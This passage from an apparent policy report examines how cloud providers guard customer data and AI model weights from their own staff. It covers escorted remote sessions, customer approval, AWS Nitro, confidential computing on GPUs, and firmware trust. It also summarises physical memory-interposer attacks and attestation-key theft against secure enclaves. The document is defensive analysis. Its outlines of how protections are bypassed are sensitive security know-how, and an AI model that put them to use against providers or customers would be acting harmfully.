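Despite these results, code review has a good reputation among security specialists. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, considers secure code review probably the most effective single technique for finding security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that finding a vulnerability may take several reviewers, which makes review expensive.

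Reviewers can also trust the wrong colleague. A GitHub user called JiaT75 first contributed to XZ, a widely used open-source program for compressing data, in 2021 and later became one of its maintainers. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) explains that the person or group behind the account had posed as an ordinary maintainer solely to plant malicious code. A digital signature shows who released the code and that nobody altered it afterwards, so it would not have exposed an attacker who released the code themselves.

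People also bypass the process for good reasons. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) looked for changes to Linux that had skipped the project's mandatory public review. It identified 12 vulnerabilities in seven months from code that arrived through private channels. Developers used these channels to fix security holes quietly, but the paper argues that an attacker could use them to add malicious code. Cloud providers have a similar problem with emergency access. If engineers can skip review in an outage, somebody needs to review their changes soon afterwards.

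### An example with 300 sessions a month

A hypothetical example shows why an escort's skill matters. If engineers held 300 escorted sessions a month and one in 1,000 was harmful, there would be 3,600 sessions a year, of which an average of 3.6 would be harmful. The session count and the rate of harm are illustrative, not estimates of what happened at Microsoft.

Escorts who recognize 10 percent of the harmful sessions in time would miss about 3.2 a year, while more skilled escorts who recognize 80 percent would miss about 0.7. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 96 percent with the less skilled escorts and 51 percent with the more skilled ones.

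So better escorts would cut misses by more than three quarters, but there would still be a roughly even chance of at least one miss in any given year. A detection rate of 80 percent may be too optimistic. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers reached about that rate only for the textbook flaw, and only after the researchers had told them the code contained a vulnerability.

The result also depends heavily on how common harmful sessions are. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, the less skilled escorts would miss a harmful session about every 31 years and the skilled ones about every 139 years. The rate may also depend on who is watching. A competent escort could deter some engineers from trying, while an engineer who can choose the time of a session might wait for the weakest escort on the roster.

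Escorts who wrongly stop 1 percent of harmless sessions would interrupt about 36 legitimate repairs a year, compared with fewer than four harmful sessions. After a few months of this, their managers might well tell them to stop interfering.

Software could help escorts read commands, but it has the same problem. *RACONTEUR* (2024) presents a tool that explains commands in plain language. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older AI model, flagged 79 percent of malicious commands when given the tool's explanations. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 16 percent of harmless ones. If these rates held for the sessions in this example, it would raise about three correct alarms and 560 false ones a year. Newer models would probably do better.

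*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the same difficulty with a different detector, which produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms, because a less sensitive detector would have missed more attacks.

A newer tool has a much lower false-alarm rate, although it checks changes to open-source programs rather than maintenance commands. In *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), it detected 90 percent of backdoors on average when a developer submitted a change, and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of harmless changes. At that rate, the 3,600 sessions would produce about seven false alarms a year, few enough for an expert to investigate each one. Maintenance commands may be harder to judge, since they are often improvised for one fault on one machine.

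### Approval by the customer

Some providers also ask the customer to approve access, as Microsoft does through Customer Lockbox. This is separate from the escort program's "Lockbox" review, which a Microsoft employee in the United States carried out.

When an Azure engineer needs direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails designated people at the customer's organization, such as the owner of the affected subscription. They can open the related support ticket to see why Microsoft wants access, then approve or deny the request. If they approve it, the engineer gets access for a stated period. Microsoft's description of the process doesn't mention showing the customer the commands the engineer plans to run.

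Customer Lockbox can therefore stop an engineer from opening a customer's data without a convincing reason. It is much less useful against an engineer who has a real ticket and does something harmful while working on it. The customer usually knows less about the provider's systems than an escort would, and often has a strong reason to approve the request because they opened the ticket to get something fixed.

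Google's Access Approval works similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google signs each request cryptographically so that its systems can check that nobody has altered it, and the customer can revoke an approval at any time. A companion service, Access Transparency, gives customers a log of what Google's staff did. The log includes the reason for the access, any support ticket, the exact resources the staff reached and the methods they ran, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency*. This log is more useful for checking an engineer's work than a record that somebody approved it.

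Google Cloud warns that requiring customer approval through its Access Approval feature may make support dramatically slower, and that its service guarantees do not cover disruption to the extent that the feature contributed to it. It advises customers not to use Access Approval for projects that need high availability and rapid support, but those projects often hold the data that a customer would most like to protect.

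Both companies also make exceptions for emergencies, legal demands and work below the customer's layer:

- Microsoft's exception for emergencies extends to investigations of security or abuse incidents. Google can approve its own request automatically in an urgent outage and log that it did so. It disables this for customers of two stricter services, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners.
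- Google does not log an access for the customer when the law prohibits it from telling them.
- Work below the customer's layer may expose data without being aimed at any one customer. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* gives the example of staff who query the average size of records in a database shared by several customers.

Each of these exceptions is reasonable on its own. For example, a provider can't reasonably leave thousands of customers offline while it waits for each to answer an email. But the exceptions cover outages, when engineers have the broadest access and the least time for review, and work on the shared infrastructure that customers' systems run on, where one person can affect many customers.

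Google also excludes its standard automated systems from the Access Transparency logs. It checks that these programs come from code that several people have reviewed for security and privacy. The exclusion is sensible because logging every routine backup would make important entries hard to find. But an engineer who got harmful code through the review might reach data without creating an entry the customer could see.

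### Logs after the fact

A log helps investigators find out who did what, which systems they touched and whose data they saw. The company can then replace exposed passwords, warn the people affected and look for the same commands on other machines. If an engineer deleted or altered files, the company may be able to restore them from a backup.

Logs can show when an engineer sent a file to another computer, but the company cannot delete that copy. If the file contains a secret such as a password, the company can change the password to make the copy useless, but a weapon design or the weights of an AI model remain useful to whoever has them.

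Monitoring can limit a theft if it interrupts the copying. An alert that cuts off an unusually large transfer after a minute might keep most of the data from being stolen. This works less well for small files, and not at all for facts an engineer remembers.

Investigators learn very little from a log entry showing that somebody ran "fix_servers.sh" if the engineer deleted the script afterwards. The provider should keep a copy of every script that runs, and store the log where neither the engineer nor the escort can change it.

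### The case for keeping escorts

Escorting lets a provider use scarce experts it otherwise couldn't. Without them, someone less experienced may cause a new fault during a repair. On any given day, the customer is more likely to suffer this harm than sabotage.

Matthew Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer, also told ProPublica that the "scope of systems they could disrupt" was limited. Splitting a cloud into sections and confining each session to one of them reduces the damage from a bad command, but it does less to protect the data in that section.

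An arrangement with a qualified escort and a view-only engineer would be much stronger than Microsoft's arrangement in 2025. Nextgov reported that the Pentagon's September 2025 rules required technically qualified escorts. If the escorts also write the commands, they only have to understand the repair well enough to carry it out. They no longer have to find something harmful hidden in another person's script, which the experiments suggest is difficult even for professionals.

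A qualified escort does not need to be able to solve the problem alone, because following a good explanation of a repair is usually easier than working out the repair. A capable administrator could ask the engineer why each step is necessary, look up unfamiliar commands and refuse to continue if the answers made no sense.

This would cost more than paying someone $18 an hour, though perhaps less than it seems. If each of the 300 monthly sessions took two hours, the work would take 600 hours a month, or roughly four full-time engineers. A provider would need more than four to cover nights and holidays, and would have trouble finding people who know enough about every service. It could start with the services that hold the most sensitive data and use pre-approved procedures for routine jobs.

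## Can a cloud be built so that its own staff cannot read customer data?

A provider can build a cloud in which almost none of its staff can read customers' data, wherever they work. AWS says it has done this by giving operators no way to log in. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that hide a customer's data from the provider even while a program is using it. These designs still depend on trusting the people who can physically open a running server and those who write and sign its lowest-level software.

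Removing access has a clear advantage over supervising it, because nobody has to recognize a harmful command in time.

### Keys the customer holds

The simplest design is to encrypt the data with a key the provider does not have. Cloud storage usually encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. The provider manages both by default, but AWS and Google also let customers keep a master key on their own equipment outside the cloud. To open a file, the provider's storage service then has to send a request to the customer's equipment to decrypt the data key, and the customer can refuse it.

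An engineer who copies files from a storage node cannot read them. The customer can also cut off access at any time by withdrawing the master key. Withdrawing the key doesn't affect copies somebody has already decrypted. If the customer's key equipment fails, the customer loses access too.

Customer-held keys stop protecting data once a program starts working on it. A processor normally has to decrypt data before it can compute on it, so the data sits unencrypted in the server's memory, often with the data key beside it. Anyone who can read that memory can read the data without the master key. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large AI model. Customer-held keys therefore protect the stored copy of a model's weights but leave the working copy exposed for as long as the model runs, which may be months.

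### AWS Nitro

AWS protects data in use by giving its operators no way to read a customer's memory. Its Nitro servers have three special components. Nitro Cards are separate boards that control the server and handle its storage and network traffic. A security chip checks the server's firmware when it starts. The hypervisor is deliberately small, and AWS engineer Anthony Liguori writes that it has no equivalent of "root", the all-powerful administrator account on most systems (*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*).

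Operators maintain the servers by sending commands from a fixed list. Each request must carry a short-lived token that identifies the operator and covers only certain resources. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. AWS logs every request, including those it refuses, and monitors the log for unusual patterns. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the servers' components never start an outbound connection during normal operation. They wait for a command, carry it out and return the result.

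Nitro also has no emergency procedure for bypassing these protections, whereas Google and Microsoft make exceptions for outages. The drawback is that engineers can't log in to a faulty server to diagnose it. Operators can still do harm with the commands they have, such as by taking machines out of service, but the quotas should limit the damage to about that of a small hardware failure.

### What NCC Group reviewed

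In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven claims about Nitro, including that no employee can log in to a server, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that servers run only tested and signed software. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. Liguori announced that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims".

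The review covered only the administrative commands, the staff who may use them, and the way AWS develops and releases the software behind them. The consultants did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and their software, or physical security. They worked mainly from interviews with Nitro's engineers and from documents, some of which they could read only on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and said they could not confirm that AWS had built what it described.

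Redford and Kuan also gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or to AWS's policies, whether voluntary or forced. The review is good evidence that the design made sense in early 2023, but weak evidence about what AWS's servers are running now.

One of its conclusions seems too strong. The consultants found that nobody could slip unauthorized functions into the system, even with an operator's or developer's access, and they based this partly on the incentives of the people involved. That argument works for staff who want to keep their jobs, but less well for an engineer who has taken a bribe or is being threatened by his government.

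AWS has since written the limits on operator access into its service terms, according to the AWS slides from 2026. A customer who discovered that AWS had broken those terms could therefore claim a breach of contract.

### Confidential computing, step by step

With Nitro, customers mostly have to trust AWS about what is running on its servers. Confidential computing gives them a report signed by the chipmaker's hardware, which they can check before handing over anything valuable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. An AI developer with encrypted weights would use it roughly as follows.

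1. The provider starts a virtual machine in confidential mode. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.
2. As the software loads, the processor calculates a "measurement" of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode and blocks the host from its memory.
4. The virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted link. If the developer rents several GPUs in one server, those GPUs encrypt the traffic between them as well.
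5. The developer asks for attestation and sends a random number with the request. The processor and the GPU return signed reports that include this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
6. The developer checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia, that the firmware versions are acceptable, and that the fingerprint matches the software it meant to run.
7. If everything matches, the developer's key system releases the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them inside its protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

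The last step is to combine customer-held keys with protection of data in use. An engineer who controls the hypervisor can still stop or slow the virtual machine, but sees only encrypted data if he reads its memory.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX work in a similar way. Asad and Grunseid write that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GPUs protect this memory with access controls rather than encryption. Yin and Wang's account fits their measurements better, since work inside the GPU ran at nearly full speed. Access controls are enough to stop a remote engineer. They would not stop somebody who could physically tap the memory, but that is hard to do because GPU memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor.

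Attestation shows which software is running, not whether that software is safe. If the developer's program has a remote login for the developer's support team, the login will work inside the protected machine too. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* partly addresses this by explaining how customers can build machine images that shut out their own staff. AWS also provides attestation for Nitro, but it signs the attestation reports itself, so they aren't independent evidence about AWS.

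### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. On an Nvidia B300, Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications, the main work of an AI model, ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Each transfer must be encrypted and sent through one of a small number of secure channels, so software that makes many small transfers slows down the most.

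In the table, the figures for answering requests are lost output, and those for training are extra time per step.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, 229-billion-parameter model, 8 GPUs, tuned | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same model, short answers | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, B300, before fixes | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
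| Answering requests, one GPU, untuned software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, about 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts, 8 GPUs | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 8 GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same training with 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |

Most of the performance lost in answering requests seems recoverable. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing one scheduling setting closed 57 percent of the gap. Yin and Wang also rewrote the loading software, which cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8. The performance lost in training is harder to recover because the loss comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

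These numbers deserve some caution. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang use Phala addresses, and both firms have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Yin and Wang had limited time with the hardware and ran most of their B300 tests only once. Neither paper tests whether the protection holds against an attacker.

### Training on many GPUs

In 2026, confidential training works on the GPUs inside one server, and the table's training results come from a server with eight Blackwell B200s. Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, could also protect several GPUs together, but the provider had to assign the server's whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. With Blackwell, a provider can divide the group among customers in sets of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang tested this with two customers side by side, each using two GPUs, and found that each could see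 only its own GPUs.

Developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs spread across many servers. These clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a GPU send data straight to the network without involving the main processor. Asad and Grunseid report that this stops working when confidential mode is on, though they did not measure the effect. The data must instead pass through the processors at both ends and through the slow encrypted channel. On one GPU, that channel carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while Yin and Wang measured 510 between two GPUs in the same server.

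A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let a GPU and a network card exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. For now, a developer could plausibly use confidential computing to serve a model that fits on one server, but would struggle to train a frontier model with it. Without it, the weights would be exposed to the provider's staff during training, even if the developer protected them afterwards.

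### Someone with access to the server

The makers of these processors never promised to protect data from someone who tampers with running hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the customer has to trust the company housing the server but not the company running the hypervisor. In most clouds, one company does both. Under this model, a technician who opens a server while it is running could be a threat, but one who handles a switched-off server is not.

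In 2025, university researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Security specialists had earlier put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers built it with colleagues from Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap.

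Those two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue presented TEE.fail, an attack that works on the current type, DDR5, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors in fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports.

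A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one server. The researchers also used theirs to get past the checks on Nvidia's GPUs, so that an AI program could run unprotected while appearing to be protected. A developer could then follow the attestation process correctly, receive validly signed reports, and still send its model's weights to a machine that an attacker can read.

According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also needs control of the server's operating system kernel, the core program that manages the machine. This is a serious obstacle for a burglar, but a cloud provider's administrators already control the host's operating system as part of their job. An administrator abroad usually can't attach a device to a server, and a remote-hands technician may have no login, but together they have both kinds of access. Keeping the two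 jobs separate is therefore a real defense, which a small provider loses if it gives both to the same person.

KU Leuven lists data-center maintenance staff as one way an attacker might reach a server, and warns that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. Remote-hands technicians routinely replace memory, so a camera recording of one opening a server and handling its memory would not look suspicious.

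### The chipmakers' replies

Intel replied that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to prevent, and that it would not list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It added that an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains this position and lists the affected products, which include the Xeon 6 family. The encouraging overhead figures in both Blackwell performance studies came from servers with Xeon 6 processors, a family that the TEE.fail attack affects.

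AMD says in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

The companies have a point, since their technical documents had already excluded such attacks. But the industry has often presented confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, and a customer who heard only that would reasonably have assumed it protected against the provider's technicians.

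A proper fix will probably require new chips. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness, which is that the processor always encrypts identical data at the same memory location in the same way. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai, who works for the Japanese confidential computing firm Acompany, considers waiting for hardware fixes "not realistic as of 2026".

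He proposes that customers check who manages a machine as well as what it is running. Each processor has a unique identification number. The organization that houses the server signs a certificate for that number, and the customer compares the certificate with the number in the attestation report. An attacker who buys a server and tampers with it at home cannot pass it off as one in a guarded data center. The check took under 10 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has developed a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

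This protects against impostors outside the data center. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and says the organization is responsible for its own premises. A remote-hands technician there works on servers with valid certificates, so the customer again relies on locks, cameras and the provider's choice of staff, the controls that confidential computing seemed to make less important.

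### Whoever signs the firmware

All these designs also depend on software that the customer did not write. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the customer must trust AMD, including its microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) and the firmware of the small security processor that manages the encryption. Intel and Nvidia customers must trust those companies in the same way. An attestation report gives the firmware's version number, but it can't show whether an engineer hid something in that version.

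The engineer could be almost anywhere. Intel and AMD, for example, both have large engineering centers in India, so a rule that only Americans may operate a cloud does not prevent engineers abroad from working on its processors. Sabotaging firmware is much harder than misusing a login, because the change has to get past colleagues and testing before the company signs it. But if it succeeded, it could affect every server that installed the update.

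An attacker can exploit some chip flaws without corrupting an engineer. In February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD's processors check the signature on new microcode, which could have let an attacker load a malicious version, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors using software alone. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who had it could produce reports showing that a machine was fully updated when it was not. Because this kind of attack needs no technician, it is a greater concern for offshore access than the memory devices, at least on those older processors.

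AMD sometimes fixes problems outside its stated scope. In December 2025 it released updates for a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). A firmware update could fix that flaw, but the memory attacks exploit how the hardware itself encrypts data.

AWS's claim that no command exists for reading customers' memory also depends on its update process. Nitro servers accept any software AWS has signed and released, so AWS could add such a command in an update, and most customers would have no way to notice. If the process works as NCC Group described, a single employee should not be able to do this, but AWS's management could decide to, or a court could order it.

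On B300 GPU servers, a program called Fabric Manager runs on the provider's side and decides which GPUs can exchange data. Yin and Wang found that a customer can use attestation to check its virtual machine and GPUs, but not Fabric Manager, its settings or the routes it has programmed. The provider's engineers maintain Fabric Manager, so a customer that rents several GPUs still has to trust them to some extent.

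### Public build logs

One way to stop a provider from changing the rules in secret is to make every software release public. Apple has gone further with this than the large cloud companies. Its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in June 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple says it left out remote login and interactive debugging, so its engineers cannot open a session on the servers even during an outage.

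Apple enters a fingerprint of each software release in a public log, which is built so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without being detected. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. Apple could still build a version that spies on users, but to use it, Apple would have to put it in the log, where outsiders might find it.

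Apple also lets outsiders inspect its system. It publishes the software images, supplies tools for running them on a Mac, has released the source code of some security components, and pays rewards to people who report serious flaws. AWS offered the public much less for Nitro, since NCC Group read internal documents that no other outsider could see.

A log helps only if someone competent examines the entries. Much of what Apple publishes is compiled code, which is harder to understand than source code, and the experiments on code review suggest that even skilled people miss a lot. Apple also designs the chips and controls the keys behind the attestation, so users have to trust its hardware just as AMD's customers have to trust AMD's.

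A GPU cloud could do the same by publishing its host software, including the programs that control the links between GPUs, and by letting customers refuse any version missing from the log. Apple also sends requests through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for someone who has tampered with one server to target a particular person. That works because each server handles only a small share of many people's requests. It would work less well for an AI developer's weights, because every server, or small group of servers, that runs the model holds a complete copy. A thief who compromises one of them may not need the others.

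## What does it take to run a cloud with staff from one country or region?

A provider that runs a cloud with staff from a single country or region needs at least five people for every position it keeps filled around the clock. Ten small specialist teams need about 53 people in total. Large providers already run clouds this way in the United States, Europe and China. But engineers elsewhere still write most of the software, and local staff often need their help with difficult faults.

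### US government regions

AWS and Microsoft each run a separate cloud for American government agencies and their contractors, called AWS GovCloud and Azure Government. AWS lets only vetted US citizens administer GovCloud, whether remotely or on site. Microsoft checks the citizenship of staff who can reach customers' data in Azure Government, and puts its operators there through a Tier 3 background investigation. These operators connect from locked-down workstations and get access rights only when they need them.

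A cloud with staff from one country or region still runs mostly the same software as the provider's global cloud. Microsoft says Azure Government uses the same underlying technology as global Azure, so it also depends on the developers who build that technology, wherever they live.

Microsoft's use of escorts was one way to handle faults that local staff could not fix. In a version of its security guidance from July 2025, the month of the exposé, Microsoft wrote that it validated the US citizenship of all support and operational staff before giving them access to Azure Government's systems. This was true only if "access" was read narrowly enough to exclude escorted engineers. A customer who read the guidance probably would not have guessed that engineers in China were involved.

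AWS had a milder version of the same problem. Until 2026, it could assign a GovCloud support case to an engineer outside the United States, and brought in a US-based engineer if the case required access to restricted resources. AWS now sends technical cases to US citizens in the United States by default. It promises "every reasonable effort" to keep cases there but doesn't guarantee it, and staff outside the GovCloud teams may still handle billing questions. AWS restricted GovCloud's administrators when the service opened in 2011, about 15 years before it did the same for support staff.

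The main independent check is the FedRAMP and Defense Department review, which relies heavily on what the provider discloses. AWS also cites a third-party review of GovCloud.

### European sovereign clouds

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Its accounts, billing and network are separate from the rest of AWS. Only AWS employees who live and work in the European Union can operate it, enter its data centers or provide support.

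AWS is now going further by gradually moving to a staff of EU citizens because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, citizens have "enduring ties to the EU". The gain seems modest, since a resident engineer is already subject to EU law and within reach of European police. The change will also shrink the pool of people AWS can hire.

AWS's teams around the world continue to develop the services and may receive operational data, such as internal system metrics, from the European cloud. According to AWS's *Design approach*, European staff can consult specialists elsewhere if they cannot solve a problem. AWS says it will design and monitor these consultations carefully, but does not say whether a specialist may watch the screen or supply commands. This matters because European staff who pasted in a specialist's commands would bring back the weakness of Microsoft's escorts.

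In an emergency, the European staff could do more by themselves. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) promises authorized EU-resident employees independent access to a copy of the source code "in exceptional cases". Amazon claims that the cloud could run indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. The staff could plausibly keep existing services running that way, but finding and fixing every new security flaw in more than 90 services they did not write would be much harder.

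In 2026 AWS published its first SOC 2 and C5 reports on the sovereign cloud (C5 is a German government standard). They cover 69 services, and the controls audited for the SOC 2 report include operation by EU residents. Both are "Type 1" reports, for which auditors check whether a company has designed suitable controls and put them in place, but not whether staff followed them over the following months, as they would for a Type 2 report.

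Microsoft's main European offer relies more on supervision. In June 2025 it announced Data Guardian, in which employees living in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers outside Europe, and a tamper-evident log records the session. This is close to escorting. Using Microsoft's own employees as monitors may help, but they still need to understand what the engineer is doing.

Google offers several levels of separation, from extra controls on its ordinary cloud to a separate cloud that a local partner runs. In France that partner is S3NS, which the defense and technology group Thales controls. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's Azure and office software in the same way. The partner's staff operate the systems, and the American company supplies the code. The partner would probably need help from Google or Microsoft to fix a fault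 deep in that code, but it can decide what their engineers see.

The French cybersecurity agency's SecNumCloud qualification is the outside check on such partners. It covers security and limits foreign ownership. S3NS obtained it in December 2025.

French ownership addresses the risk of American court orders, which hiring Europeans does not. AWS's European staff work for a German company that Amazon owns, and an American court can give orders to Amazon. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* recounts testimony to the French Senate in June 2025, in which Microsoft executives said they could not guarantee that French data in EU data centers was safe from US agencies. AWS requires its European staff to take part in reviewing any US demand for data. AWS reports that it has not disclosed any business or government content stored outside the United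 States to the US government since it began publishing the figure in July 2020. That record is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen if an American order conflicted with European law.

### Azure in China

Microsoft's own engineers are outsiders to the Azure cloud in China. Microsoft describes it as a physically separate cloud that Shanghai Blue Cloud, a subsidiary of the Chinese data-center company 21Vianet, operates independently. Microsoft supplies the technology, and 21Vianet runs the service and signs the contracts with customers.

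Microsoft's cloud partnership with 21Vianet in China began in 2014. China restricts foreign ownership of telecommunications infrastructure, and a policy issued in 2017 required Chinese companies to operate cloud services, according to Caixin Global's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (2018). Caixin Global attributes these limits partly to concern about information security. Chinese rules kept Microsoft from operating its own cloud in China during the years when it let engineers there help maintain the Pentagon's cloud.

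If 21Vianet's staff cannot repair a fault, they may need help from Microsoft's engineers, who know the code best. Those engineers would need 21Vianet's permission to see the system, and somebody at 21Vianet would have to supervise them. The companies publish little about how this works, such as whether a Microsoft engineer can log in or who checks the commands. The arrangement would be a useful comparison with the American escorts, because the supervisor works for a different company from the engineer and has less reason to please them.

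As independent checks, Microsoft lists international security certifications, SOC audit reports and certification under China's classified protection scheme. These cover the whole service and do not specifically address the supervision of Microsoft's staff.

### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position (a "seat") filled at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. If each person spends a fifth of that time on leave and training, 32 working hours remain, and the seat takes 5.25 people. Ten specialist teams with one seat each need about 53 people.

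Three sites eight time zones apart need almost the same number of people, but nobody has to work nights. The table assumes part-time staff can fill fractional positions, and it rounds up each site's total.

| People needed | One site | Three sites, eight hours apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, one seat each | 53 | 18 at each, 54 in all |
| Ten teams, two seats each | 105 | 35 at each, 105 in all |
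| Ninety teams, one seat each | 473 | 158 at each, 474 in all |
| Night shifts | Every night | None |

Global staffing is cheaper because the same people can look after many regions. A provider with 53 specialists spread over three continents can use them for its data centers in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Virginia. If it opens a cloud that only EU residents may operate, the specialists in Asia and America cannot work on it, and the provider must hire up to 53 more.

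Spreading staff across the EU does not remove night work. Helsinki is two hours ahead of Lisbon, so eight-hour daytime shifts in the two cities cover only ten of every 24 hours. The same shifts in New York and Seattle, which are three hours apart, cover eleven.

If a provider requires a colleague to approve each risky command for security, one engineer working alone at night isn't enough. The provider needs a second qualified person on duty, which doubles the minimum staff to 105 for ten teams, as the table's second row shows. It could instead wake somebody at home, but repairs would take longer.

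On-call duty changes the figures, because an engineer on call can do other work or sleep until an alarm goes off. Google's minimum of eight engineers for a single-site team would mean 80 engineers for ten teams, but they would spend most of their time improving the systems. This is probably a better way to keep experts than asking them to watch a screen at night.

These numbers are minimums. A team of five or six can keep a position staffed even if none of them has seen a particular rare fault before. If the team's only expert on a storage system resigns, it may still have enough people to fill the rota. Global teams also have gaps in expertise, but they can ask a colleague who wrote the code.

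### Prices, missing features and hiring

European customers probably pay about 10 to 15 percent more for AWS's sovereign cloud than for its ordinary region in Frankfurt. Patience (2026) reports in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* that AWS gave this range, and adds that customers pay a similar premium for AWS's US government cloud. tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS, compared six services in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) and found a price difference of about 15 percent for each.

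Another comparison, by european.cloud, found the sovereign cloud slightly cheaper for three services, but its author could not explain the disagreement. The reason may be that the prices are in different currencies. In tecRacer's figures, a terabyte of storage costs €247.58 in the sovereign cloud and $250.88 in Frankfurt, so the sovereign price looks 1 percent lower before the euros are converted into dollars.

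The premium also covers separate buildings, networks and billing systems, so it can't be used to work out the cost of local staff. If AWS employed 473 operators at an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost about €71 million a year or, over ten years, less than a tenth of the €7.8 billion Amazon plans to invest in the project. For a cloud of this size, wages look like a smaller obstacle than finding people with the right knowledge, although Microsoft's Indy Crowley had argued that hiring US citizens would make the government's move to the cloud too expensive.

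Customers also wait longer for some features. The sovereign cloud opened with more than 90 services, while AWS offers over 200 worldwide. It launched without GPU servers for training or running large AI models. tecRacer found that AWS planned to add its content delivery service at the end of 2026 and several tools for building and releasing software in early 2027. Limited staff may explain some of these delays, but setting up any separate cloud takes time.

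Some of the missing features are security tools. Microsoft says Azure Government lacks its Advanced Threat Protection for two kinds of database. The Chinese version of Intune, which manages companies' phones and computers, doesn't connect to outside services that detect threats on phones, according to Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China*. A customer who moves to a restricted cloud to reduce the risk from foreign staff may therefore lose some protection against ordinary hackers.

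Figures on hiring are scarce. AWS and Microsoft don't publish how many operator jobs they fail to fill or how long recruitment takes. Amazon expects its German investment to support an average of 2,800 full-time jobs a year, but doesn't say how many of those jobs will involve operating the cloud. AWS's gradual move to EU citizens suggests it can't replace its current staff quickly or doesn't want to lose them.

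### Code from outside

Restricting staff to one country or region prevents direct logins from abroad, but it does much less to control software updates that come from there. AWS's global teams write code for the European cloud, and Microsoft supplies the technology that 21Vianet operates. Local staff can delay an update or test it first, but they cannot refuse updates for long because many fix security holes.

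S3NS says it quarantines Google's updates and examines them before release. This should catch known malware and obvious changes in behavior. A flaw that an engineer planted carefully is much harder to find, as the experiments on code review suggest.

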